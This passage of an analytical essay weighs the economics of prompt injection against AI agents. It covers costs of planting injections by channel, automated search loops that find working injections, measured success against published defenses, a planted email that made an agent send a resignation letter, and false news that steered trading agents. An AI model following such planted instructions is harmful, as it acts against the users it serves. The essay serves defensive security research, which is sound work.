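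Levchenko and colleagues measured how concentrated the payments were among banks, but they did not close any accounts to see what would happen. The small number of banks could mean that very few will accept this kind of business, or that sellers had never needed to look for others. Losing a bank would do lasting damage only in the first case. Card networks could already fine or expel a bank that broke their rules, but the researchers concluded that this pressure was not yet enough to stop the trade. UC San Diego, where many of them worked, suggests that policymakers in Western countries may be able to intervene effectively. This is plausible because the buyer's own bank takes part in every card payment and could refuse to pay a suspect bank abroad.

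An attacker collecting the $3 fee from the opening example would face the same bottleneck if the agent paid by card. The page that Zscaler found also accepted cryptocurrency, which needs no merchant account, so a defense at this step would have to cover the agent's payment methods as well as its payees. It would not stop an injection that steals a document.

### Why mass attackers reuse old exploits

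Mass attackers on the web were using about 100 of the 50,000 software flaws in public databases, according to earlier evidence cited in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021). This contradicts the assumption behind the standard advice to fix every severe flaw, which is that attackers will eventually use all of them. The paper's explanation is that an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw, takes a lot of work to develop and little to keep using, so an attacker has little reason to build a new one until patches have made the old one unprofitable.

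In their model the attacker chooses when to introduce the next exploit. In the notation of the profit formula, with *F* as the cost of developing the new exploit and *v* as the revenue from each hijacked machine, the best time to do so is:

*T* = (1/*δ*) × log[*F*/*v* − *δA*/(*λ* + *δ*)]

Here *A* is the number of machines that the new exploit would reach and the old one cannot, *λ* is the rate at which owners patch their machines, and *δ* is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. The ratio *F*/*v* is the number of machines he has to hijack to pay for the exploit. He waits longer if that number is larger, and acts sooner if the exploit reaches more new machines. An exploit for a second flaw in the same version of the same program reaches no new machines, so *A* is zero and he has little reason to build one. Doubling *F* then delays him by the same amount of time whether *F*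 was large or small. In this model, raising the attacker's fixed cost delays him, but each further doubling adds no more delay than the previous one.

To test this, the researchers used records from Symantec's security software on more than a million computers. The records, extracted in 2013, cover up to three years of attacks on each computer. The "two million attack signatures" in the paper's subtitle are 2,324,500 observations, each describing a pair of successive attacks. The data contain only 1,573 distinct signatures, which are the patterns the software uses to recognize attacks.

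Attackers reused old exploits for years. When two attacks were 1,000 days apart, the second used the same exploit as the first in about 20 percent of cases. In every category of software, the most common pair was two attacks on the same flaw. Attacks on two different flaws in the same version were generally rare, although the results for server software were unclear. The clearest exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7. A look at the code showed that the second exploit was essentially the first with parts rearranged and variables renamed. It took almost no work to make, so the model would predict that attackers would use it.

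Allodi and colleagues discuss other possible explanations for these patterns. Perhaps few people have the skill to write reliable exploits, and they are too busy, rather than unwilling, to write more. Attackers may also struggle to find suppliers for the other parts of an attack. The paper's full statistical model accounts for only about 13 percent of the variation in how many machines were attacked, so other factors influence much of what attackers do. The data source probably also exaggerates reuse somewhat, because security software recognizes familiar exploits more easily than new ones.

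For prompt injection, the Internet Explorer exception may be a better guide than the rule. Blocking the only exploit in circulation for a program can bring years of relief if the next one requires weeks of expert work, but very little if the attacker can quickly reword an injection so that it works again. The researchers also assume that keeping an old exploit working takes almost no effort, since criminals can automatically disguise the same malicious code within minutes. They say attackers might behave differently if this became much harder. A company could make it harder by retraining its agent every few weeks, provided that the retraining breaks old injections.

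### Why criminals ignored industrial control systems

Industrial control systems are the small computers that operate factory machines, pumps and the heating in large buildings. Tens of thousands of them are directly connected to the internet and obey commands from anyone, because their communication protocols have no passwords or encryption. Security researchers had been warning about this for nearly a decade when Dodson, Beresford and Thomas, in *When will my PLC support Mirai?* (2020), asked why the predicted mass attacks had not happened. (A PLC is a common type of industrial controller, and Mirai is malicious software that infected hundreds of thousands of webcams and routers in 2016.)

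The weakness persisted. The researchers tracked more than 10,000 devices over four years. Over 60 percent stayed at the same internet address for years, and fewer than 25 percent ever received a software update, so an attacker had almost unlimited time to study them. The total number of devices was approaching 100,000 and still growing.

Next, the researchers looked for criminal interest in three places:

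- A security company gave them a year of records from 120 honeypots, decoy devices that exist to attract attackers, in 22 countries. About 1,000 of 80,000 interactions tried to change how a device behaved, but all except nine of these were Mirai variants attacking a decoy router.
- They searched 70 million posts from criminal forums, covering more than ten years, and found fewer than 30 relevant discussions. Several were tutorials on finding exposed devices, and nothing suggested a community that was developing tools to attack them.
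- They scanned the roughly 150,000 internet addresses that showed signs of Mirai infection each day. Fewer than 1 percent also hosted an industrial device, and even there the infected machine was probably a router at the same address.

Each method can miss some activity. The researchers read only English posts on publicly accessible forums. Honeypots catch indiscriminate attacks well but cannot measure how often a skilled attacker targets a particular plant. Still, a large criminal trade in hijacked controllers would probably have shown up in at least one of the three.

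Dodson and colleagues attribute criminals' lack of interest mostly to high costs and low payoffs. The devices come from dozens of manufacturers and run different software, so an exploit for one model might work on only a few thousand of them. Even the manufacturer with the most exposed devices had fewer than 10,000, compared with 2.5 billion Android devices worldwide. Buying equipment to practice on could cost thousands of dollars, and writing the exploit would take an expert months. The controllers had too little computing power to mine cryptocurrency and held no files that a victim would pay to recover. Tampering with one might also stop a production line, which would draw attention to the intruder. Criminals had easier ways to make money, including ordinary ransomware against the Windows computers in the same factories.

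### Inferring safety from few attacks

The industrial devices had very little protection. Attackers left them alone because attacking them was not profitable, but the study identifies several developments that could change that even if the devices become no less secure. Manufacturers are adopting common software, so one exploit may work on many models. One product, CODESYS, already supported at least 360 types of device. Newer devices have more memory and processing power, which makes them more useful to a botnet, and many run Linux, for which criminals already have tools. Better security on webcams and routers could also push attackers toward other targets.

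Attackers' costs can also fall suddenly when someone else releases a finished attack. Mirai's author published its source code on a forum, and people who could not have written it started building their own botnets. The WannaCry ransomware, which infected hundreds of thousands of Windows computers in 2017, used an exploit that the US National Security Agency had allegedly developed and another group had leaked. An estimate of *F* based on the cost of developing an attack from scratch no longer applies once the finished attack is freely available.

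Injections could appear rare on the live web even if agents are vulnerable to them. Attackers may find ordinary phishing more profitable, too few agents may have access to money, or victims may not be noticing the attacks. A low count is more reassuring if it stays low while the number of agents that can make payments grows and tools for attacking them get cheaper. Even then, the count reflects attackers' choices at current costs, and a company that relaxed its defenses because of it could lower those costs.

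The evidence is also mostly about profit. Kanich and Levchenko studied people selling goods, and Allodi and colleagues deliberately left out the specialized groups that pursue a few valuable targets. Their model could count prestige among hackers as income, but they could not measure it. Two of the attacks in the industrial study may not have been for profit. NotPetya, which spread from Ukrainian accounting software in 2017, looked like ransomware but included no way to decrypt the victims' files, and Dodson and colleagues regard it as an attack meant to cause disruption. BrickerBot permanently disabled the devices it infected, and its creator claimed to have destroyed more than 10 million of them to stop Mirai from spreading. If that was his real motive, closing bank accounts would not have deterred him. Higher development costs might have, since he relied on techniques that Mirai had already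 made public.

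## What it costs to plant an injection where an agent will read it

Spammers needed botnets to send email cheaply enough to make a profit. A prompt injection attacker also has to deliver his text. Planting it adds to his fixed cost *F*, and getting one more agent to read it is the marginal cost *c*. In most places where agents read, *c* is zero or very close to it, so a lower success rate alone may not deter him.

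### Costs by channel

| Channel | First placement | Each further exposure | What limits reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own web page | Free hosting, or roughly $10 a year for a domain name | Nothing if agents find the page through search; the price of a click if he advertises | Search ranking, removal from search results |
| A comment or review on someone else's site | An account, often about 10 cents | Nothing while the comment stays up | Moderation, account age, how many comments the agent reads |
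| Email | A list of addresses and a way to send | Under a hundredth of a cent to send, but far more per email that reaches an inbox | Spam filters, sender reputation |
| Calendar invitation | As for email | As for email | Whether the calendar shows invitations from strangers |
| Code repository | A free account | Nothing | The project's popularity, review by its maintainers |
| Registry of packages or agent tools | A free account and something to publish | Nothing | How many people install it, removal by the registry |

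A new web page is cheap because nobody reads it yet. To get readers, the attacker has to improve its search ranking, as the makers of the fake Python documentation did, because paying for clicks would cost far more than the attack earns. Search advertisers commonly pay tens of cents or more per click, while the $3 fee earned 0.3 cents per exposure even at a 10 percent success rate.

Search engines can make it harder for planted pages to rank. *SearchInject* (2026) tests a filter meant to keep these pages out of the results a model receives, and finds that it lets fewer through while barely changing the ranking of clean pages. But the study fixed all the planted pages in advance, so no attacker tried to get around the filter. Its test collection also left out links, freshness and publisher reputation, which are probably the signals hardest for an attacker to fake.

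A comment avoids the ranking problem because the page it appears on already has readers. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, assumes that an outsider can write product reviews, influence the ratings attached to them and supply a seller's product information, but cannot touch the payment system or the user's request. The outsider needs an account to do this. Most platforms check new accounts by texting a code to a phone number, and these verifications are sold openly. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index that tracks their daily prices for more than 500 platforms. According to Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?*, a verification costs an average of 8 cents for Facebook or Shopify, 10 cents for X and 12 cents for Amazon. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index cites a NATO-affiliated research center's finding that €10 buys 200 finished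 comments.

With email, the attacker pays for every message, including those that a filter stops. At the 2008 price of about $80 per million, each message cost 0.008 cents to send. But Gmail let only about 70 per million of Storm's pharmacy emails into the inbox, so at that price each one that arrived would have cost more than a dollar. If injections got through at the same rate, and the agent read only the inbox, no mass campaign for a $3 fee could make money at that price. That delivery rate comes from a crude campaign in 2008, though, and a well-written email to one executive would have a much better chance of getting through.

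Calendar invitations are usually sent by email, and some calendars display a stranger's invitation before the recipient accepts it. An agent that checks the day's schedule may then read text that its owner has never seen. Showing invitations only from known contacts would stop most mass attackers from using this method and inconvenience few people.

The cost of planting an injection in a code repository or package registry is harder to estimate, because accounts are free and the attacker's effort goes mostly into attracting users. His own repository, like his own web page, starts without readers, but a comment on a popular project has them immediately, until a maintainer deletes it. If he publishes a package or tool, he has to persuade developers or their agents to install it, perhaps by imitating a popular name. An agent typically reads the descriptions of its installed tools each time it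 starts work, so installing a malicious tool once can expose the agent to the injection hundreds of times.

### One false report and many trading agents

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) gives the most explicit accounting of delivery costs, for an attack on agents that read the news and trade stocks. The attacker posts false news from a public account on a platform such as X. Wang and Saxena call this information injection, because the posts contain no instructions and corrupt only the evidence the agent relies on. Information injection changed the agent's decision in 62 percent of runs, compared with 14 percent for ordinary prompt injections. Two reports of about 30 words, one claiming that a chief executive had been arrested, changed the decision for all 15 stocks in every run.

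To estimate the financial effect, the researchers ran a backtest, which replays a trading strategy on historical prices. They gave an agent $10,000, let it borrow another $10,000, and had it trade six stocks day by day over two months. The agent saw only information available at the previous day's close, and its orders went through at the next opening price. The false reports encouraged buying in some runs and selling in others.

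Each report that encouraged buying led the agent to place orders worth about $16,000, or 80 percent of what it could spend. The attacker spent less than a cent generating the text and a negligible amount posting it, and additional victims added no cost. The victim still owned the stock, so the attacker did not gain the $16,000. On average, a single report left the victim $30 better off when it encouraged buying and $125 better off when it encouraged selling.

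To make money, the attacker has to buy the stock before the agents do and sell it once their orders have raised the price. One order for $16,000 barely moves the price of a large company. Wang and Saxena estimate the movement at $5 to $20 per agent for a thinly traded stock, and treat that as an upper limit for the larger companies in their backtest. If the attacker could capture $10 per agent, his expected profit would be:

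expected profit = *N* × *p* × $10 − *F*

Here *N* is the number of agents that read the report at about the same time. At a success rate of 62 percent, ten agents would bring the attacker $62 and a thousand would bring $6,200. His gain may grow faster than *N*, because orders that arrive within seconds of one another can move a price more than the same orders spread over a day. Agents that read different feeds, or read the same feed hours apart, add much less.

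Nobody knows how large *N* is. Robinhood, an American broker, began letting customers connect outside agents to their accounts only in 2026, and people with a profitable trading agent tend not to say so. The $10 is also an estimate, and the attacker would need trading capital and a broker, both of which the study assumes he lacks. The backtest therefore supports the claim that an attacker can use a false report to direct a victim's trades at almost no cost, but not the claim that anyone could make a living from it.

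The near-zero cost also leaves out part of the delivery. The researchers placed each false report directly in the text that the agent read, whereas a real attacker would have to get a stranger's post into a news feed. In 2013 the Syrian Electronic Army had to hijack the Associated Press's Twitter account to post its false report of explosions at the White House. US stocks then lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. If an agent reads any post on X, the attacker doesn't need to hijack an account. In a small test on one stock, deleting the named source from the report of the arrest cut the report's success rate from 100 percent to zero. The agent therefore relied on the named source, even though anyone could type one for free.

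### Charging senders in computation

If injections are too easy to deliver, a defender could try to make each delivery take more work. Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that an email's sender should have to solve a small mathematical puzzle before the recipient's software accepts the message. If the puzzle took ten seconds of computing, someone writing to a friend would hardly notice, but a spammer with a million recipients would need almost four months on the same machine.

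The puzzle must be moderately hard to solve, very easy to check, and no cheaper to solve in bulk. In their simplest version, software turns the message, the time and the recipient's address into a number *x*, and the sender has to find a number *y* such that:

*y*² ≡ *x* (mod *p*)

In this formula, *p* is a large prime number, not the attack success rate. Finding the answer takes about a thousand multiplications if *p* is 1,024 bits long, and the recipient can check it with one. Because *x* depends on the address, the sender needs a new solution for every recipient. Dwork and Naor also let recipients exempt people they know. In other versions, an authority could sell legitimate bulk senders a shortcut.

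This would raise *c* without anyone having to recognize spam. In 2004, Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost up to $1 a day to run, and assumed he would want to earn another $1 for his labor. Spammers had once charged 0.1 cents per email, and Laurie and Clayton thought they could charge that again because sellers of mortgages and fake medicines made enough per sale to pay it. At that price, a spammer needs to send 2,000 emails a day from each computer to earn $2. Each puzzle has to take 43 seconds to keep a computer below that number.

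The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists, which would leave honest senders a margin of a factor of 33 if all computers solved the puzzles equally fast. But spammers would buy fast computers, and even the fairest puzzles then available took four times as long on slow ones, which reduced the margin to a factor of about 8.

Spammers could also steal the computation. If they controlled a million infected computers, reducing spam to 1 percent of legitimate email would mean limiting each computer to 250 messages a day, with a puzzle that takes 346 seconds per message. That left a margin of only about 4. Laurie and Clayton compared these limits with the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that between 0.6 and 1.6 percent exceeded the daily limits. Because many people switch on a computer, send a batch of email and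 switch it off again, the share rose to between 5 and 13 percent when the limits were applied by the hour.

The calculation based on spammers' earnings probably made the puzzle harder than necessary. Kanich and colleagues later found that Storm's pharmacy campaign took in less than a hundredth of the 0.1 cents per email that Laurie and Clayton feared. But the calculation for infected computers does not depend on what an email earns, and the spammers behind Storm had such computers.

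Both calculations assume that every sender faces the same puzzle. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, acknowledged that requiring a puzzle only for a first contact might change the result, but expected this to add many complications. In 2007, Liu, in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, argued that proof-of-work could work if unknown senders had to solve hard puzzles, while senders with a clean record solved easy ones and went back to hard ones after sending any spam. Liu cites an email security company's estimate that 30 percent of email came from addresses it had not seen before, and that over 95 percent of this was malicious. On those figures, at most 1.5 percent of all email was honest mail from new senders, so giving new senders hard puzzles would have affected few honest ones.

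### Agents that choose what to read

Simple postage, where a sender solves a computing puzzle for each message, is less useful on the web than in email because an agent chooses its sources, while an email recipient gets whatever people send. If websites had to solve a puzzle every time an agent read a page, the most popular honest shops would have to do the most computing. If they solved only one puzzle per page, an attacker would spend a few minutes of computing on text that 100,000 agents might read.

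More elaborate puzzles face the same difficulty. Singh, Roy and Pushkala (2025), in *Security Without Detection*, proposed "economic denial" for small internet-connected devices, combining puzzles with decoy data, enforced delays and padded responses. Without the padding, their formula for the attacker's cost is:

cost = attempts × (1 + decoys per real item) × (cost of a puzzle + delay × value of the attacker's time)

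Singh and colleagues assume 10,000 attempts, 0.3 decoys per real item, an eight-second delay and an attacker whose time is worth $50 an hour. Their formula gives $0.32 for the puzzles and $1,444 for the waiting, although the paper prints $3.20 and $144. Almost all of the cost is therefore the attacker's wage for waiting, which a program can do unattended. They also exclude attacks that succeed with a single message. The puzzles and delays would not affect an injection on a web page either, because the agent fetches the page without the attacker sending it anything.

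An agent can refuse to read a source, or read it without acting on it. Its operator might let it buy only from shops that have traded for several years. An established shop already meets that condition, while an attacker has to trade for years or buy an established shop's history. Laurie and Clayton objected that a proof-of-work requirement heavy enough to stop spammers would also stop ordinary senders, but that objection does not apply to established shops under this rule.

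Distrusting newcomers also penalizes the honest ones. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) showed that where people can easily obtain new identities, cooperation depends on newcomers "paying their dues", which means accepting poor treatment until they have a record. Email newcomers were mostly malicious, so treating them badly made sense. New shops and code libraries are presumably mostly legitimate, so an agent that ignores them loses more than an email filter that blocks new senders.

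Strangers can still choose who receives their emails and calendar invitations, so the objection holds there unless known contacts are exempt. A site's reputation also doesn't extend to everyone who writes on it. An agent that trusts Amazon may still read a review from an account that cost 12 cents, so a defender would have to judge the reviewer as well as the site.

### Delivery costs a defender can raise

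Over the year to July 2025, the average phone verification cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only 26 cents in the United States and 10 cents in Britain. The University of Cambridge, whose researchers run the index, attributes the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. A platform that accepts phone numbers from any country benefits little from high prices elsewhere, because attackers can buy numbers from the cheapest countries.

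Account age is harder to fake, but attackers can buy accounts that already have a history. A columnist in the Press Herald put the price of a verified social media account created in 2009 at about $900. This single, undated figure is thousands of times the price of a new account.

What an identity costs per exposure depends on how long it lasts. If the platform closes the account after the attack, he has to buy another, so part of his fixed cost becomes a marginal cost. In the example of the $3 fee, where 1 percent of agents are worth hijacking, an account pays for itself only if it survives this many exposures:

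| Identity | Price | At a 10% success rate | At a 1% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account verified with a British number | $0.10 | 33 | 333 |
| Account verified with a Japanese number | $4.93 | about 1,600 | about 16,000 |
| Old verified account | $900 | 300,000 | 3 million |

Expensive accounts work best as a defense when moderators remove injections quickly and few injections succeed. An attacker can earn back the price of a ten-cent account before any moderator sees the comment, but probably not the price of a $900 account, unless they find a very popular page or can sell the account afterwards.

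Platforms, search engines and registries control most of these measures, but they may not bear the losses when an agent goes wrong. The company that makes the agent can decide which sources the agent may read and how much history a source needs before the agent spends money based on it. The company cannot make text expensive to write or stop anyone from publishing a page, and once an injection is on a page the agent trusts, it cannot make the attacker pay each time the agent reads it. It also has little control over whether attackers hijack trusted accounts, such as a news account or a colleague's mailbox.

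These costs matter mainly to attackers who need many attempts. The attacker in the earlier example who wanted an executive's mailbox could rationally spend $10,000 on a single try, so a $900 account would be well within budget.

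## Experiments on the cost of finding a working injection by automated search

An attacker who can plant text for almost nothing still has to find text that works. In the example of the $3 fee, the attacker's whole fixed cost *F* was $150, a guess at the price of a ready-made tool. Language models can now write and test injections with little human help, and researchers who use them this way often publish how many tries they needed and occasionally what they paid.

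### How the search works

The search runs a copy of the target agent, or a similar agent, on a practice task. An attacker model proposes a batch of injections, and software places each one in a page or email that the agent reads. A judge, often another language model, scores how close the agent came to the attacker's goal. The search then gives the most promising injections and their scores to the attacker model, which writes the next batch. This repeats until the agent does what the attacker wants or the budget runs out.

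In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) treat most adaptive attacks on language models as versions of this loop. In the simplest version, the attacker model stays fixed and learns only from the past attempts in its prompt. In another, reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker model, making it more likely to write text like its past successes. Training requires more resources at first, but the trained model can then write injections for many tasks.

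The number of tries an attacker needs depends heavily on what they see after each failure. Imagine a lock with three dials of ten digits each. A thief who learns only whether the lock opened may have to try all 1,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at its correct digit, he needs at most 30 tries. Scoring failed injections gives an automated search similar partial feedback. Nasr and colleagues note that with only a success-or-failure signal, the search is little more than random guessing, so they had a model grade each attempt from 1 to 10 and also passed on a description of what the target had done. Seeing the target's reasoning can help further, for example by showing whether the agent overlooked the injection or noticed it and refused.

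### Queries, computing time and dollars

Researchers usually state the budget in queries, where one query is one run of the target on one candidate injection. The attacker's bill is:

search cost = queries × (writing + running the target + scoring) + training + labor

Two searches with the same number of queries can have very different costs. *AutoPI* (2026) compares four search tools on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. Its own tool used 0.6 seconds of GPU time per attempt, two others used 1.8 and 2.9 seconds, and the fourth used 14.4 seconds. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, 800 attempts would cost 27 cents with the cheapest tool and $6.40 with the most expensive.

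Published dollar figures often cover only part of an attack's cost. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) prices the model that writes the final injection at $0.14 per million tokens read and $0.28 per million written, and reports the resulting cost per sample in ten-thousandths of a dollar. That figure excludes the training rounds, the runs of the target and four other components of the attack. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) gives a cost of $0.0223 for rewriting known attacks with GPT-5.6-Terra, or at most about two cents per original attack, and this covers only the writing.

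Trying injections that someone has already written is also cheap. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) ran 460 trials on small models for a total of 36 cents, less than a tenth of a cent per trial. But the cost of each success also depends on how often the injections work. In one part of the study, they worked between 5 and 15 times on GPT-4o-mini, depending on their wording, and never on Claude Haiku.

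### Twelve defenses under a larger search budget

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output. For most of the defenses, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing against a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve.

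The researchers tested eight of the defenses on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, each combining a user's task with an attacker's task. The search used Gemini-2.5 Pro as the attacker model and could make up to 800 queries per scenario. Against the other four defenses, the researchers used reinforcement learning, running 32 sessions of five attempts for each sample and repeating this as the attacker model improved.

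These attacks generated injections automatically, but people did much of the preparation. The researchers chose an attack for each defense and edited the attacker model's instructions. For the attacks based on reinforcement learning, they also devised a scoring rule for each defense and gave the attacker model the methods section of the paper that proposed the defense. They also checked the successes by hand. Information about the defense helped the attacker in at least one case. MELON, a defense that runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares the agent's actions in the two runs, let through 76 percent of attacks when the attacker model had no information about it and 95 percent when the model had information about how it worked.

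People still found injections that the search missed. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contestants and the search both attempted 29 combinations of scenario, model and defense. At least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69 percent, leaving about nine that it did not break within 800 queries. The search ran only once on each combination, however, and the researchers expect that several independent runs would have done considerably better.

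The study was meant to find out whether the defenses could be broken, not how much that would cost. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense is not secure in the sense that cryptography is if a cluster of GPUs can break it in 24 hours. That is a reasonable standard for a guarantee, but the cost of a day of computing can still deter a thief. Eight GPUs for a day cost $384 at the assumed $2 an hour each, while the $3 fee brings in only $300 from 100,000 exposures at a 10 percent success rate.

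Their results contain some evidence about cost. For each model and defense they give the median number of queries before the first success, counting only the searches that succeeded. A real attacker also pays for the searches that fail. If every failed search uses all 800 queries and *s* is the share that succeed, then roughly:

queries per success = median + 800 × (1 − *s*)/*s*

| Model | Defense | Searches that succeed | Median queries when they do | Queries per success, including failures |
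|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | None | 100% | 13 | 13 |
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 99% | 14 | about 22 |
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | PIGuard (a filter) | 71% | 46 | about 370 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | None | 100% | 14 | 14 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign (extra training) | 96% | 37 | about 70 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 75% | 58 | about 325 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 47% | 73.5 | about 975 |

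The last column is a rough estimate, since it uses the median in place of the mean. It also assumes that the attacker keeps searching, though the searches mostly stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries. An attacker who gave up at 200 would need about 130 queries per success against PIGuard on Gemini-2.5 Pro, still ten times as many as without the filter. Meta-SecAlign, which Nasr and colleagues say provides essentially no protection against adaptive attackers, made the search about five times as long. These relative increases are substantial, but the search without a defense is so short that one five times as long is still short. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74 to 39 percent.

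*PIArena* (2026) found a similar spread with a different attack, which started from a library of known strategies. The attack needed an average of 1.0 rounds of rewriting against the weakest defense the paper lists and 4.6 against the most resistant. It took about eight seconds per sample.

### The price of a successful injection

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, give the most direct estimate in dollars. They trained a model to resist injections that an automated search had found in up to 240 attempts, then attacked it. A successful injection cost an average of $34.90 against the hardened model, compared with $5.92 against a less resistant one. The number of queries to the target only about doubled, from 109 to 227, but the cost per query rose from about 5 cents to 15. Counting only queries would therefore miss most of the increase in cost.

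These averages also leave out failed searches, and most searches against the hardened model fail. In a separate AgentDojo test with 800 attempts per task, Nasr and colleagues' attack succeeded on 8.8 percent of tasks against that model, compared with 78.8 percent against Meta-SecAlign. If a failed attempt also costs about 15 cents, a search that uses all 800 costs $123. The attacker would pay for about ten failed searches per success, bringing the cost of each success to about $1,300. This estimate combines figures that may come from different attacks, so it indicates only the likely size of the gap.

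The difference matters a lot for the $3 fee. At a 10 percent success rate, with 1 percent of agents worth hijacking and free exposures, the attacker earns back $35 after about 12,000 exposures and $1,300 after about 430,000. But he would pay the higher price only if he couldn't choose his tasks. The average success rate covers all the tasks in the test, and he needs only one that pays. If he can recognize the easier tasks in advance, he will search for injections there and pay closer to $35.

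An hour of a skilled programmer's time would probably cost more than $35. In most of these experiments, the computing costs less than the labor of setting up the search, though the papers give no figure for that labor. If the labor costs $800 and the computing $6, a defense that multiplies the computing cost by six raises the total by less than 4 percent. The defense raises the total much more if it also forces the attacker to think of a new approach.

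### Why more successful attacks can produce a weaker defense

A developer can use the same search to harden an agent by collecting the injections that work and training the agent to ignore them. In *PIPETTE* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology tested whether a more successful search provides better training material. They ran two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small models on 560 practice tasks. Both tools train an attacker model by reinforcement learning.

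Against the first model, Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69 percent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33 percent and collected 4,282. PISmith tested 64 candidates in each of 250 training steps and RL-Hammer tested 128, so PISmith needed about 2.2 tries per working injection and RL-Hammer about 7.5. Against the second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods collected nearly the same number of working injections.

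He and colleagues then retrained each model on each collection by two methods, reinforcement learning and imitation of correct behavior. They tested the retrained agents against three attacks not seen in training. The table shows how many of 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
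| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |

The larger collection gave the weaker defense in three of the four setups, but only the first difference is large. The other three are one or two tasks each and could easily be chance. The experiment is evidence that a larger collection does not guarantee a stronger defense, but it is weaker evidence that a larger collection usually produces a weaker one.

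As an explanation, He and colleagues propose that the tools kept finding the same few tricks. Once an attacker model finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete, it earns its reward most easily by reusing it on other tasks. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in the text. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their attacker model met this requirement by changing capitalization and wording or by adding irrelevant text.

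To measure variety of method instead, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each injection worked and reduced the descriptions to 32 basic strategies. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well these strategies explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. RL-Hammer's collection leveled off at about 0.2 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped improving early. Nobody has checked this score against human judgment, and the researchers do not claim that only lack of variety weakened the defense. In a small jailbreak experiment, Tava (2026, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*) also found that training made the attacker more successful and its attacks less varied.

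The repetition harms the defender more than the attacker. An attacker needs only one trick that works, and rewording it a thousand times may help get it past a filter, but a developer who trains against all thousand versions may have fixed only one vulnerability. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, therefore suggests asking how many of the thousands of attacks in a vendor's tests were really the same attack.

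He and colleagues built their own tool, also called PIPETTE, which gives the attacker model an extra reward for working injections that use a new strategy. It then trains the agent to check its planned actions against the user's request. They tested the hardened agents with two searches that could rewrite an injection about 250 times per task. These are the results of the more successful search:

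| Model | Tasks hijacked before hardening | Tasks hijacked after hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

The 40 tasks were a hard test for the defenses, because simple attacks had already worked on all of them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. But the attacker was fairly weak, a 4-billion-parameter model with general-purpose instructions and no advice about PIPETTE. A stronger attacker model or a larger budget might do better. The researchers used only 40 tasks because running both searches on all 420 could have taken 209,160 runs of the agent for each model and defense. An attacker who needs only one working injection would not need that many runs.

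### OpenAI's attacker and the effect of cheaper computing

OpenAI's automated attacker for Atlas also learns by reinforcement learning. Before choosing a final injection, it can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the target agent on the draft and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and can repeat the test several times. In one successful attack, an email planted in the user's inbox told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter instead.

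OpenAI says the attacker can steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies missing from both the company's human testing and outside reports. The company has not said how often the attacks succeed or what the search costs. It claims an "asymmetric advantage" over outsiders because it does not show them the agent's full reasoning. It also hopes to stay ahead through its access to the model's internals, its knowledge of the defenses and its large computing resources.

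The advantage from hidden reasoning is plausible, but no published experiment measures it for Atlas. In terms of the lock, OpenAI hears the clicks and an outsider may not. The outsider can make up for this with more tries if tries are cheap enough. If a defense or an information advantage multiplies the attacker's computing cost by *R*, and the price of computing falls by a factor of *g* each year, the attacker's cost is back to its old level after:

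*T* = log *R* / log *g* years

A successful injection cost 5.9 times as much against the hardened model of Chen and colleagues. Falling prices would cancel that increase in about two and a half years if they halve every year, or in nine months if they fall tenfold every year. For the thief who needs 1,000 tries instead of 30, the increase is 33-fold and would last five years at the first rate and eighteen months at the second. These rates are illustrative, but the price of a given level of ability can fall very quickly, as it did for the password searches by Carlini and colleagues.

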